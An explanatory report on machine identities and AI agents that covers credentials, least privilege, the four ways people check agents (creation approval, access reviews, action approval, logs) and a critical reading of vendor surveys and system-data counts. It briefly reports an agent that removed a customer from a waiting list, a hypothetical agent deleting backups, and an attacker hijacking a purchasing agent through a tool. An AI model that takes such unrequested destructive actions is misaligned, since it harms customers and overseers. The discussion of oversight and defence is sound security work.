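# The growth of machine identities and human oversight of AI agents

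## What machine identities are and how people check them

A machine identity is an account or credential that software, rather than a person, uses to prove what it is to another computer system. The security industry also calls this a "non-human identity". Programs have long used such identities to sign in to one another. For example, a shop's website signs in to its stock database, and a payroll program signs in to a bank. More recently, organisations have begun to connect AI agents to the same systems. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as a file reader, an email account or a command line.

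For example, a company might keep its customers' orders in a database and use a program to back up the database every night. The program's identity is the name it uses on the database server, such as "backup-job". Its credential is the password, key, token or certificate that proves this identity. A permission is a rule on the server about what an identity may do. The backup program needs only one, which lets it read every table but change none. Checking the credential is called authentication, and checking the permission is called authorisation.

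The difference matters most when a thief steals the credential, because the thief can then do whatever the permissions allow. If backup-job can only read, the thief can copy the orders but cannot alter them. If a hurried administrator once got rid of an error message by giving the job full rights, the thief can also delete everything. Security people therefore follow the rule of least privilege, under which an identity should have only the permissions its task needs.

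The administrator could have skipped all this by typing a personal username and password into the backup script. Microsoft's *Understand workload identities*, a training page for developers, warns against this. Anyone who finds the saved password can pose as the administrator. The job may also break as soon as the organisation adds a security check to human sign-ins, such as confirming a login on a phone, because nobody is awake to do that at two in the morning.

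### Credentials, and what a copy is worth

A program traditionally runs under a service account, a standing account created for a program instead of a person. The account is only a name with permissions attached, so the program still needs a credential to use it. The main kinds of credential differ in who issues them, how long they last and what a thief gains by copying them.

| Kind | Who issues it | How long it lasts | If someone copies it |
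|---|---|---|---|
| Service account | An administrator or developer, sometimes the cloud platform | Until someone disables or deletes it | The account's name is useless alone; a copy of its key or password gives the thief all its permissions |
| API key (a string of characters that a program sends with each request) | The service that the program calls | Usually until someone revokes it | It works for anyone who holds it |
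| OAuth token (lets one application act in another within stated limits, often on a user's behalf) | An authorisation server, typically after a user or administrator consents | From minutes to months, depending on the issuer | It usually works for the holder, within its limits, until it expires or someone revokes it |
| Certificate (a signed statement that ties a name to a cryptographic key) | A certificate authority | Until the expiry date written in it | The certificate is harmless alone; a copy of the matching private key lets the thief pose as the program |
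| Workload identity | The platform that runs the program | The identity can persist, but its credentials expire quickly and the platform replaces them | A stolen credential soon stops working |

A credential that works for anyone who holds a copy is a secret, and one that stays valid until someone revokes or replaces it is long-lived. Credentials that are both, such as many API keys, cause problems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology points out in *Back to the Future*, a post on agents and identity, that an API key does not prove who is calling. A key also often gives access to the whole service instead of just the part a program needs, and developers leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. The old remedy is rotation, which means replacing the credential with a new one and making the old one invalid. Someone has to remember to do this and know every place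 where the old key is stored.

Workload identities avoid much of that work. The platform checks properties of the running program, issues a short-lived credential and renews it automatically. Microsoft's *Workload identity federation* describes how programs running outside Microsoft's cloud can also reach protected resources without a stored secret. Google Cloud tells customers to avoid service account keys whenever possible.

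The rows of the table overlap in practice. According to Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview*, a program can hold a key for its service account, sign a request with that key and exchange the request for an access token. A backup job that does this has an account, a key and a token, so someone counting "non-human identities" might record one item or three. Cloud Security Alliance's *We Are Fixing the Wrong Problem in Non-Human Identity Security* uses that term for accounts, keys, tokens, bots and automated agents. Microsoft's *Workload identities overview* also counts devices such as phones and sensors as machine identities, uses "workload identity" for software identities in general, and says that the industry's terms are inconsistent. Published counts disagree partly because of these overlaps and differences in terminology.

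### When the program is an AI agent

Suppose the company replaces the backup script with an AI agent and tells it to keep the orders recoverable. On most nights the agent does what the script did. But if the storage is full one night, the script would have stopped with an error, while the agent might compress the files, look for space elsewhere or delete the oldest backups. Deleting them is either sensible or disastrous, depending on facts that nobody put in the instruction.

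In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that developers largely fix the steps of traditional software in advance, while an agentic system can choose its steps at run time based on the task and whatever it reads along the way. An engineer can go through the backup script line by line, list each operation and grant exactly those permissions. No such list exists for the agent. A draft concept paper from NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks the public how to establish least privilege for software whose required actions may not be predictable at deployment. This is hard because an agent with narrow permissions keeps stopping to ask for more, while one with broad permissions can do things that nobody foresaw. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recounts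 one such case, in which an Australian gym-booking assistant removed another customer from a waiting list.

A service account is an entry in a directory, and an agent is software that may sign in through one. A reviewer can infer less from the entry when an agent uses it. The reviewer can tell fairly exactly what backup-job will do tonight from its permissions and script, but an agent's permissions show only the outer limit of what it can do. Better credentials do not make the agent's actions easier to predict. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) observes that a workload identity proves which process is running but does not guarantee what that process will do next.

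Agents can also pass authority on. The backup agent might start a second agent, a sub-agent, to test whether last night's copy can be restored. The sub-agent needs to read the copy but doesn't need access to the live database, so it should receive fewer permissions than the backup agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online sign-in, calls this narrowing scope attenuation. It has to hold each time authority is passed on, and the system that receives the final request should be able to verify the whole chain back to the person who started it. Methods exist for narrowing a token's permissions, but cancelling a token is harder. Some designs let an agent make a restricted copy of its token without contacting the issuer. If the user then withdraws the first agent's access, there is no clear and immediate way to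 extend that withdrawal to the agents further down the chain.

Many agents have no identity of their own, and this affects counts of machine identities more than any other change. When an employee installs an agent on a laptop, it runs under the employee's account and can reach everything that account can. NIST describes this arrangement as common and convenient. A database server treats the agent's requests as the employee's, and South notes that systems often record a request made by an agent on a user's behalf exactly as they would record the user's own. A company could therefore give such an agent to every employee without adding any machine identities to its directory.

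In a cleaner arrangement, the agent presents a token that names both the person who granted the authority and the agent using it. South calls this "delegation" and the borrowed login "impersonation." Whether some of the checks below are possible depends on which arrangement is used.

### Where a person can check

People can check a machine identity by approving it when someone creates it, reviewing its access from time to time, approving individual actions before they happen, or reading the logs afterwards.

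Approving a new machine identity is like making a hiring decision. When a developer requests an identity called backup-job, for example, the reviewer sees a form or a few lines of configuration listing its name, purpose, owner and requested permissions. The reviewer is usually a system administrator, a cloud platform team or, for sensitive systems, someone in security. Catching a mistake takes the least work at this stage, because the amount of review depends on how many identities are created and not on how active they are later.

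Approval of new identities is also easy to bypass. Google's cloud creates some service accounts automatically when a customer switches on certain services. On a platform that issues workload identities, a person approves a template but never sees the individual identities created from it. An agent that uses an employee's login has no new identity to approve. Approval can also become outdated. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical company that examined its purchasing agent's permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that it uses, gains the agent's access to contracts and payments, and sets off no alarm.

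An access review is meant to find permissions that identities no longer need. Audit rules often require these reviews at intervals. The reviewer, typically a manager or the owner of the application or data, receives a list of identities and their permissions and must confirm or revoke each permission. A good list also shows when the identity last used the permission. The work grows with the number of permissions, so an account with forty permissions requires forty decisions, and the reviewer must make them again at the next review even if nothing has changed.

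These reviews were developed for employees, and a manager at least knows whether an employee still works there. It can be hard to find out whether backup-job is still in use. Microsoft says that it is hard to track when a workload identity is created or when it should be revoked. Google Cloud warns customers that they may lose track of which service account serves which purpose, and suggests putting the purpose or a contact's name in the account's display name. *What are non-human identities?*, by Okta, which sells identity software, recommends giving every identity a designated owner and reviewing permissions regularly. But owners leave, and the security non-profit OWASP ranks improper offboarding first among the risks of non-human identities, according to The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025). Improper offboarding means that an identity stays active after an employee has left or a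 service has closed.

If a reviewer confirms an account that nobody needs, attackers could still use it. Deleting an account that a program still uses makes the program fail, and the failure may go unnoticed. If the program makes backups, for example, people may not find out until they need one. Google Cloud therefore advises disabling an account before deleting it, since an administrator can re-enable a disabled account. Agents are harder to review because an agent may later need a permission it has never used.

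Action approval is rare for conventional software. A script that copies orders every night doesn't need permission for each run, because whoever approved the script also approved its future runs. An agent has no fixed script, so many agent products stop before certain steps and ask a reviewer to allow or refuse the command. The reviewer, usually the person who gave the agent its task, sees a single proposed action with varying amounts of explanation and may have to guess how it fits the plan.

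When a person must approve each action an agent takes, the work grows with the number of actions. South gives the example of an advertising analyst who tells an agent to move a budget to wherever it earns the most clicks. That instruction could produce hundreds of separate requests within seconds, and if the analyst is asked about each one, they will stop reading them. NIST compares the result to a known attack on human logins, in which the attacker floods a phone with sign-in requests until the owner taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent that sends too many requests can have the same effect without an attacker. The alternative is to ask only about risky actions, but then oversight depends on who or what decides which actions are risky.

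The remaining check is to review logs after an identity has acted. Logs record which identity did what and when, and security analysts, auditors or incident investigators usually read them in response to an alert or a complaint. Logs also grow with the number of actions, so if the time spent reading them stays the same, people examine a smaller share. Some organisations monitor logs live, which gives them a chance to interrupt. In a July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends live monitoring, along with the means to halt an agent and, where necessary, reverse what it has done. An administrator can restore a deleted file from a backup but cannot recall customer data that has already left the company.

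A backup job writes nearly the same few lines to its log every night, so an unusual one stands out. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe agents' logs as long chains of reasoning with large amounts of context, often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes it hard to extract useful information. Where several agents share a task, the record may be split among them. In the hypothetical purchasing case, the log looks legitimate because a trusted agent made the payments. If the agent used an employee's login, the investigator may not learn that an agent was involved.

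The same guidance recommends human control points before, during and after each of an agent's tasks. Detailed instructions for doing this will not be ready for some time. The project that Booth and colleagues' paper launched at NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still collecting comments, according to the centre's page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which uses "SI" (super intelligence) to mean AI.

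More reviewers and more prompts would help only if people can check properly. A manager who confirms every line of an access review without reading it appears to keep up, as does an employee who allows every action. Evaluating the four checks therefore means asking which of them can keep pace as identities, permissions and actions multiply, and how often people checking at that pace catch what should have been stopped.

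## What surveys of security leaders report

A widely quoted estimate of 109 machine identities for every human identity comes from Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026). The security company commissioned the market research firm Vanson Bourne to survey 2,930 cybersecurity decision-makers at companies and public bodies in 20 countries in March and April 2026. The figure is the average they reported, and it includes 79 AI agents.

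CyberArk's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025) gave a ratio of 82, up from 45 in CyberArk (2022). Both figures come from the same survey series as the 109 that Palo Alto Networks reported a year later. CyberArk, which makes identity software, is now part of Palo Alto Networks (Malinga, 2026, *Identity security gap widens as AI accelerates*). Vanson Bourne, the pollster, has worked with CyberArk on the survey since 2018, according to its own account of the study, *2025 Identity Security Landscape* (2025). Commentators sometimes count this source twice. For example, Jarmolowicz (2026), in *Non-human identities are outnumbering humans. Can your controls keep up?*, cites 109 from Palo Alto Networks and "more than 80-to-1" from CyberArk and attributes the difference to methodology, but the second number is the same survey's result from the year before.

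### What the expected growth adds up to

The 2026 respondents expected the number of AI agents in their organisations to increase by 85% over the next 12 months, machine identities by 77% and human identities by 56%. Because human identities would grow too, the ratio of machine to human identities would rise only from 109 to about 124 (109 × 1.77 ÷ 1.56).

Palo Alto Networks counts agents as machine identities, so the 77% presumably includes them. An organisation with 100 human identities and the average ratio would have 10,900 machine identities, made up of 7,900 agents and 3,000 service accounts, keys, certificates and the like. A year later it would have 19,293 machine identities (10,900 × 1.77), including 14,615 agents (7,900 × 1.85). The other kinds would number 4,678, an increase of 56%, which is also the expected growth in human identities.

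| | Per human identity in 2026 | Growth over 12 months | Per human identity a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 79 | 85% | 94 |
| Other machine identities | 30 | 56% (implied) | 30 |
| All machine identities | 109 | 77% | 124 |

On this reading, agents account for the whole rise in the ratio. If the 77% excludes agents, the ratio would reach about 128, and agents would account for roughly four-fifths of the rise. Both results are approximate because multiplying averages ignores differences in size and growth between organisations.

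The table's figure of 30 machine identities per human, excluding agents, is hard to reconcile with the 82 of all kinds that CyberArk reported the year before. If the non-agent figure was also 30 in early 2025, agents made up the other 52. But CyberArk was still describing agents' privileged access as a future threat at that time. If there were few agents in 2025, the number of service accounts, keys and certificates per human fell by more than half in a year. Nothing else in the 2026 survey suggests such a fall, and 49% of respondents named machine identities as a main cause of identity growth.

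A change in definitions could explain the drop. A company may have listed a chatbot's account as a service account in 2025 and as an AI agent in 2026. The questions may also have changed, since Vanson Bourne describes choosing which ones to "keep, adjust or replace" for the 2025 edition. A reworded question could also explain much of an earlier jump in the share of organisations that defined a privileged user as human only, from 61% in CyberArk's *Identity Security Threat Landscape Report 2024* (2024) to 88% a year later. It seems unlikely that over a quarter of organisations narrowed their definition in twelve months while the industry was warning them about machine access. The sample also changed, from 2,400 respondents in 18 countries to 2,600 in 20. Some respondents may have been guessing about both the definition and the ratio.

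The expected 56% growth in human identities is also odd, because employers do not plan to increase their staff by half in a year. Respondents may have been thinking of accounts, since one employee can have an account in each of a dozen applications. If so, "109 for every human" means 109 machine identities per account, and if each employee had three accounts, there would be 327 per employee. Palo Alto Networks writes "for every human" in one place and "human identities" in another, and it prints the survey questions behind its charts but not the question behind the ratio.

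Earlier forecasts in the series give another reason for doubt. Respondents to the 2023 and 2024 editions expected the total number of identities to grow about 2.4-fold within 12 months, and the 2025 edition forecast a doubling that year. Together these imply about 11.5-fold growth. But the number of identities per human, including the human one, grew only about 2.4-fold, from 46 in the 2022 edition to 110 in the 2026 edition. The forecasts and these ratios could both be right only if the number of human identities had grown almost fivefold. The forecasts were probably far too high, and there is little reason to trust the 85% forecast for agents more.

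### Why a count is hard to give

The software company ManageEngine surveyed 515 identity and security leaders in the United States and Canada. Help Net Security's *Identity security planning for 2026 is shifting under pressure* reports that nearly half put their ratio of machine to human identities above 100 to 1, which would mean more than a million machine identities in a company with 10,000 employees. Few organisations keep the records to support such a figure. Only 12% of respondents had automated lifecycle management for machine identities, meaning software that creates, tracks and retires them, and many relied on ad hoc tracking or periodic reviews. Even if every organisation with automated management were in the group above 100 to 1, about three-quarters of that group would lack it. Some of those may have another kind of inventory, but the rest must have estimated their ratios.

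Palo Alto Networks counts service accounts, secrets, certificates, tokens, workload identities and AI agents as machine identities, so a single program, such as a backup job, can add several items to the total.

Agents are even harder to count. At 79 per human identity, a company with 1,000 employees and one account each would have 79,000 agents. *AI Agent Security & Identity*, a questionnaire for a 2027 survey of practitioners, asks how many agents an organisation has in production, and its highest answer is "more than 100". It also offers "I don't know". These options appear to be designed for much smaller numbers. Part of the difference may come from how people count short-lived agents. If an agent starts fifty sub-agents to finish one task and each gets its own identity for ten minutes, a yearly total will be far higher than a count at any one moment. Agents that use an employee's login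 instead of their own identity lower the count.

An average also hides how much organisations differ. If nine companies have 50 machine identities per human and a tenth company has 640, their average is 109, though none of them is close to it. The real spread may well be this wide, since some sectors in ManageEngine's survey reported ratios of 500 to 1. Palo Alto Networks publishes no median, which would show what a typical respondent said. The Story Thailand's *Palo Alto Networks* (2026) gives a ratio of 111 for the Asia-Pacific region, which is close to the worldwide figure but does not confirm it, because both figures come from the same survey and depend on the same estimates.

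In a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS, 76% of organisations reported growth in their use of machine identities, according to ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*. This is decent evidence of widespread growth, because people can judge the direction of change more easily than the number. A manager can notice steady requests for new service accounts without having seen a full inventory. The figure doesn't show how fast use is growing.

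### What organisations say they do

Questions about an organisation's own practices are also easier to answer. A security manager may not know how many keys exist but should know whether the team has a procedure for cancelling one.

In a Palo Alto Networks survey, behavioural monitoring (watching for unusual actions) and credential revocation were each applied to AI agents by between 36% and 45% of respondents, depending on whether the agents were autonomous, conversational or generative. Yet 91% believed they could rapidly contain a compromised agent. An organisation could do so without either control, for example by switching off the server the agent runs on. But only 41% had incident procedures that included disabling user or service accounts, and the same share had procedures that included revoking tokens, keys or certificates, so many of the 91% seem to be relying on steps they have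 not written down.

Organisations also lack firm control over older kinds of machine identity. In the same survey, 56% said they could not effectively enforce least privilege for service accounts continuously. Respondents estimated that only 39% of privileged access was temporary, meaning it was granted for a task and then removed. The rest was standing access, which an attacker with stolen credentials can use at any time.

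For *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026), Sophos, another security company, had Vanson Bourne survey 5,000 IT and security leaders in 17 countries in early 2026. When asked how often they rotate or audit service accounts and other machine identities, 11% said continually, 23% weekly, 38% quarterly and 20% every six months. Sophos counts only the first two groups as doing this "regularly", so it reports that just one in three organisations does. With the quarterly group included, the share is 72%. Every three months may be often enough for an access review, but it is far too slow for replacing a leaked key. Because the question combines the two tasks, the answers cannot show which one organisations neglect.

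SpyCloud, which sells protection against stolen identity data, surveyed 750 security leaders and practitioners in North America and Europe in June 2026 for its *2026 Identity Threat Report* (2026). It found that 91% of organisations used AI tools or agents with access to internal systems, but only 56% had a formal policy and clear ownership for the privileges of agents and other machine identities. Another 41% relied on informal processes or partial ownership. In those organisations, it may be unclear who should answer for a permission in an access review.

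Announcing its results in September, SpyCloud (2026) stressed that 95% of organisations believe they have adequate visibility into machine identities exposed to attackers, while 36% monitor for such exposure. The monitoring figure deserves more weight because it describes an activity, whereas a respondent can call visibility "adequate" without having checked. Delinea, which also sells identity software, reports a similar contradiction in its *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026). Most respondents were highly confident that their systems were ready for agents at scale, but many also acknowledged gaps in governing them.

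### Executives and practitioners

Confidence also varies by role. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 54% of top executives believed that their organisation was completely effective at continuously enforcing least privilege, while 61% of practitioners disagreed. At most 39% of practitioners therefore agreed, at least 15 percentage points below the figure for executives.

The report also does not define these practitioners, beyond calling them the people "doing the work". By job title, 34.7% of the sample were top executives, 51.1% senior managers, 12.8% managers and 1.4% (about 41 people) "senior individual". Most of the practitioners must therefore have been managers of some kind, unless the result rests on a few dozen answers.

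SpyCloud's sample contains more people who handle alerts and investigations. SpyCloud reports that 66% of executives thought they had adequate visibility into machine identities, against 50% of frontline operators. The operators were only 11% of the sample, or about 82 people, so even with random sampling the true gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 29 points. The 66% and 50% also cannot be based on the same answer as SpyCloud's 95%. If half the operators and a third of the executives had said no, at most 88% of the whole sample could have said yes. The two lower figures probably refer to a stronger level of agreement.

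ManageEngine's survey also found that senior leaders reported more visibility than the people who run the systems. Help Net Security attributes part of this to dashboards that emphasise how many accounts the tools cover and omit what those accounts can do or whether anyone uses them. For example, an executive might see that the company has catalogued 95% of its service accounts, while the administrator knows that several hundred of them have full rights and no known owner.

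None of the three comparisons is strong alone, but all three give the same result, and practitioners have more direct knowledge of the facts. They may have other reasons to sound worried, such as wanting more staff. Still, executives usually set the budget for reviewers and tools, and they are less likely to pay for more checks if they believe the existing ones work.

### Reported breaches

The surveys also cover breaches, and the results depend heavily on the question. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 90% of organisations reported at least one successful identity-related breach in the past 12 months. Sophos, using the same pollster at about the same time, found 71%. The samples differ, since Sophos included only organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees. Palo Alto Networks also asked about several categories of breach, which may have reminded people of incidents they would otherwise have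 forgotten. SpyCloud's figure was 68%, for "identity-based events", which include the exposure of login details through phishing.

In the CyberArk surveys, the share of organisations reporting two or more breaches fell from 93% in 2024 to 87% in 2025 and 83% in 2026, while the number of machine identities grew. Changes in the wording or the sample could easily produce a fall of that size, so it is weak evidence that breaches became less common. It also doesn't support the claim that more machine identities have meant more breaches.

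An organisation can report only the breaches it notices, so a low reported rate can reflect poor detection. SpyCloud sorted its respondents into four levels by how well they monitor and manage identities. At the lowest level 71% reported an event, and at the next level 84% did. SpyCloud suggests that the second group notices more of the events that affect it. At the two highest levels the rate fell to 58% and 51%, which may mean that good practices prevent breaches.

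Sophos reports in its summary that weak management of machine identities was a cause in 41% of identity breaches. That percentage comes only from the 510 organisations that failed to stop their most serious attack before it did damage, and respondents could choose several causes. Of the 510, 207 organisations cited weak management, about 4% of the full survey sample. Among those 207, 24% rotated or audited machine identities at least weekly, compared with 34% of all respondents. The difference is too large to attribute easily to chance, but it does not establish that more frequent rotation would have prevented the attacks, because organisations that neglect rotation may also neglect many other security practices.

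SpyCloud's press release misreports a related result, stating that 37% of organisations able to see stolen session cookies (small files that keep a user logged in) had events, against 50% of those that could not. These rates cannot both be below the overall rate of 68%. According to the full report, 37% of organisations with events could see stolen cookies, compared with 50% of those without events. These figures imply event rates of about 61% with that visibility and 73% without it. The release therefore makes the benefit of visibility look larger, and the risk of an event much lower, than they were.

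### How far to trust the answers

Every company behind these surveys sells products for the problems its survey describes. The Palo Alto Networks report says that agents have created a gap in governance "that only AI-driven controls can fill", and its closing pages advertise Idira, the company's own identity platform. A sponsor can get a useful result without falsifying anything, by choosing questions to which almost any honest person gives a worrying answer. For example, 84% of the respondents said that their organisation could "at least moderately improve" its awareness of what connectors and service accounts can access, but a well-run security team would probably say the same.

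Respondents have an incentive to make their own departments look good, so an admission that a control is missing is more believable than a claim that it works. The shares reporting automated lifecycle management (12%), monitoring of exposed machine identities (36%) and basic controls on agents (36% to 45%) are therefore more likely to be too high than too low, at least for the kinds of organisation that took part. SpyCloud's margin of error of 3.58 percentage points covers only chance differences in who was sampled, not flattering answers or guesses about things that nobody has counted.

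The ratios are the least reliable findings, because they depend on such guesses and on definitions that change from year to year. The true average could be a third of 109, or several times as high. Whatever the ratio, a security manager who cannot revoke an agent's credentials has the same problem.

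## Counts taken from cloud and identity systems

Some security companies count identities in their customers' systems instead of asking managers for an estimate. A customer lets the company's software read its cloud accounts, staff directory and other systems. Each system can list its own accounts, often with their creation dates, permissions and latest use. The software collects the lists, sorts the entries into people and programs, and divides one total by the other. It would find the account called backup-job even if the engineer who created it had left and nobody else remembered it.

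This removes the guesswork, but the software covers only the systems that a customer connects, and companies that buy it may not be typical. The security company also decides what to count as a machine identity and when to count. Sysdig's *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* (2025) found that 60% of containers (packaged programs that run in the cloud) lasted a minute or less. As with short-lived agents, a count at one moment would miss most of the identities that such programs use in a day.

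### Entro's rise from 92 to 144

The highest ratio from system data comes from Entro Security, which sells software for managing machine identities. Its report, *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report H1 2025* (2025), gives 144 machine identities for every human, up from 92 in the first half of 2024. *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl, Secret Exposure* (Cabra, 2025) reports that Entro analysed more than 27 million machine identities in the first half of 2025, and that their number had grown by 44% in a year.

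The ratio, however, rose by 56%. If both figures describe the same organisations, the number of humans must have fallen by about 8% (1.44 ÷ 1.56 = 0.92). If Entro divided all the machine identities by all the humans, 27 million identities would correspond to about 188,000 people, down from about 204,000 a year earlier. A change in the sample seems a more likely explanation than employers cutting jobs or clearing out old staff accounts. If Entro signed up a few software companies with small staffs and a lot of automation, its ratio would rise even if no customer created a new identity. Entro might also have averaged its customers' separate ratios, in which case the 44% and the 56% can't be combined to work out the change in the number of humans. Only a comparison of the same customers in both years would separate real growth from a change of customers.

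Cabra also reports that 7.5% of machine identities in the cloud were between five and ten years old, and contrasts this with employees, whose median time in a job is 3.9 years. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because half of employees have stayed longer than 3.9 years, while most of the machine identities were probably less than five years old. Age alone also doesn't show whether anyone still needs the old identities, which is what matters.

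In AWS, Amazon's cloud, 5.5% of the machine identities had full administrator rights. Cabra thinks the share is probably higher at other companies, because Entro's customers already take the problem seriously. It could equally be lower, if companies tend to buy this kind of software after discovering that their machine identities are badly managed. Either way, Entro benefits from large numbers, and so does SailPoint, an identity-software company. SailPoint's acquisition of Entro was a topic at SailPoint's conference, according to SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front line of enterprise security* (2026).

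### Sysdig's 40,000 to 1

Sysdig (2025), a cloud security company, reported an average of 915 users and 41,605 service accounts per organisation, or about 45 service accounts per user. The company described this in its report as "a 40,000x difference", and announced in March 2025 that machine identities outnumbered humans by 40,000 to 1. Somebody probably subtracted 915 from 41,605, which gives 40,690, instead of dividing.

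Sysdig describes several distortions that remain in the corrected ratio of 45. One comes from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, where Sysdig found up to 67 times as many users as in Amazon's or Google's. Azure's directory also handles sign-ins to Microsoft's office software, and the data counted people again each time they logged in to a new application that relied on the directory. Sysdig says one employee with Outlook, Word, Excel and a few similar programs appears as seven users. This inflates the human total and makes the ratio too low.

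Unused service accounts have the opposite effect and raise the average. One organisation had more than 1.6 million unassigned service accounts. In a sample of 100 organisations, it alone would add more than 16,000 to the average.

To reduce both effects, Sysdig removed the 11% of organisations with excessive numbers of users or service accounts. The averages fell to 152 users and 5,330 service accounts, or 35 service accounts per user. These averages describe an ordinary customer better, but if the two sets otherwise cover the same organisations, the excluded 11% held about 89% of all the service accounts and 85% of all the users. That is about 47 service accounts per user, so removing these organisations changed the ratio much less than the averages.

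Nearly 15% of organisations had no user accounts in their clouds because their staff sign in through an outside service. These organisations have no ratio of their own, since they have no users to divide by, but their service accounts still raise the average. If they also made up 15% of the filtered sample and had as many service accounts per organisation as the rest, removing them would lower the ratio from 35 to about 30.

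Sysdig also called machine identities "7.5 times more risky" than human ones. It got this figure by dividing 60% by 8%, both shares of organisations. In 60% of organisations, it found service accounts with administrator rights and keys that nobody rotated. In 8%, it found users who lacked either a second login check or key rotation. Only service accounts had to have administrator rights to count as risky.

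The number of accounts matters too, since an organisation with 35 times as many service accounts as users has many more chances of having a risky one. If every organisation had 152 users and 5,330 service accounts, all equally likely to be risky, and 8% of organisations had a risky user, about 95% would have a risky service account. With the same account numbers, the reported 60% would mean that a single service account was only about a third as likely to be risky as a single user. Organisations vary too much in size for this to be a proper estimate, but it shows that the 7.5 ratio cannot support a claim about individual accounts.

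A year later Sysdig reported the opposite. In *Cloud security has hit its human limits*, Morin (2026) writes that humans make up only 2.8% of accounts but are "still more risky than machine identities". That share implies about 35 machine identities per human (97.2 ÷ 2.8). Sysdig (2026) calls the gap a "growing chasm", but the 2025 ratio was also 35 after Sysdig filtered out some kinds of organisation. If the 2.8% includes those kinds of organisation, the right comparison is with the unfiltered 2025 ratio of 45, and the ratio would have fallen.

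### Veza's 17 to 1

Veza (2025), another identity-software company, analysed accounts at large companies and found a much lower ratio of 17 machine identities for every human. Veza's definition, which covers service accounts, API keys, tokens, certificates, bots and more, is broader than Sysdig's, yet its ratio is half as high. Different definitions therefore cannot fully explain the spread between 17 and 144. The kinds of company and the systems they connected must also matter.

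The choice of human total also changes the ratio, even within a single set of data. Help Net Security's *Non-human identities push identity security into uncharted territory* reports that Veza found 2,188 machine identities, about 0.01% of the total, controlling 80% of cloud resources. That implies roughly 22 million machine identities and, at 17 to 1, about 1.3 million humans. Veza also found 3.8 million dormant accounts, which it says are 38% of all users in the companies' sign-in systems, so those systems must hold about 10 million accounts. Dividing the machine identities by these accounts instead of by people gives a ratio of about 2 to 1. Because the 0.01% is heavily rounded, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.4 to 1, which is still far below 17 to 1.

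Veza had reported the same ratio, 17 to 1, a year and a half earlier in its 2024 report. Both reports also put the share of inactive users at 16.5%. It would be surprising for two separate measurements to match so exactly, so Veza may have carried some older results into the new report.

### How old the keys are

Some measurements from system data don't require counting people. For example, a cloud platform records when it created each key, so a monitoring company can measure how long keys stay valid. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports this measurement for thousands of organisations that use Datadog's monitoring software, mostly with data from September 2026.

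Datadog measured the share of accounts with a key more than three years old. Between 2023 and 2026, the share rose from 20% to 30% for IAM users, which are standing AWS accounts that people or programs can use, and from about 17% to 29% for Google Cloud service accounts. For applications registered in Entra ID, Microsoft's directory, it peaked at about 17% in 2024 and then fell to about 13%.

These percentages cover only accounts with an active key, so they can rise even when the number of old keys stays the same. Suppose a company has 100 such accounts, and 20 of them have a key more than three years old. If it moves 33 of the other 80 to short-lived credentials, 20 of the remaining 67 accounts have an old key, and the share rises from 20% to about 30%. Something like this may be happening in AWS, where Datadog also found more organisations using sign-in methods that need no stored key.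 That would be better than a growing number of old keys, but it would still mean that companies are modernising their newer programs and leaving the oldest credentials in place.

Where an AWS account had several active keys, Datadog used the age of the oldest. This is the right choice for judging risk, because if an engineer creates a new key for the backup job but forgets to disable the old one, the rotation is incomplete and the old key still works.

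Companies also keep creating new long-lived keys. In Datadog's data, 43% of IAM users, 41% of Google Cloud service accounts and 66% of Entra ID applications had an active key less than a year old. Some of these keys must be replacements, which good rotation would produce, but others belong to new programs.

AI services have become another source of such keys. Nearly half of the organisations that used Google's Gemini had long-lived Gemini keys, compared with only 17% of those using Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Azure creates long-lived keys by default when a customer sets up its AI service, and 97% of organisations left that setting unchanged. Reviewers can easily overlook these keys in an access review because nobody asked for them.

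### Direct counts of AI agents

Microsoft has published several counts of agents from Agent 365, a registry that companies use to list and manage them. When Microsoft announced the product in November 2025, its IT department reported more than 100,000 agents inside the company. By March 2026 the number was above 500,000, according to Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust*, and customers' registries already held tens of millions. In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since the product's launch in May.

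An agent in these counts is an entry in the registry. At first the registry listed agents integrated with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026) describes a wider range, including agents made by employees in SharePoint or Teams, agents built by developers in Microsoft's programming tools, and agents from other companies' platforms. The registry records each agent's owner, where it was created and who should use it. An entry might be a purchasing agent that places orders or a helper that answers questions about a folder of documents, so many entries may not choose or carry out actions.

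Most of Microsoft's own agents seem to do very little. In the 28 days before the March announcement, they produced a little over 65,000 responses a day for employees, or about 1.8 million in total. That averages fewer than four responses for each of the 500,000 agents. The responses were surely spread unevenly, so a large share of the agents probably produced none. Some may do background work that never leads to a reply, which these figures would not include. By August, an agent called Cowork had 58,000 active users inside Microsoft, but it also counts as one agent among hundreds of thousands, so the total does little to help an administrator decide which agents to check first.

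Microsoft now also copies agents into the registry from platforms such as Salesforce, Databricks and Amazon Bedrock, and looks for agents on employees' own devices. An agent that has run in Salesforce for a year can therefore appear as new in Microsoft's count, which makes the registry less useful for measuring growth. The wider scope does make it more useful to administrators. Redmond Channel Partner reports that the registry also helps them find duplicate, unused and ownerless agents, and that Microsoft's IT department was still checking the inventory for errors in August.

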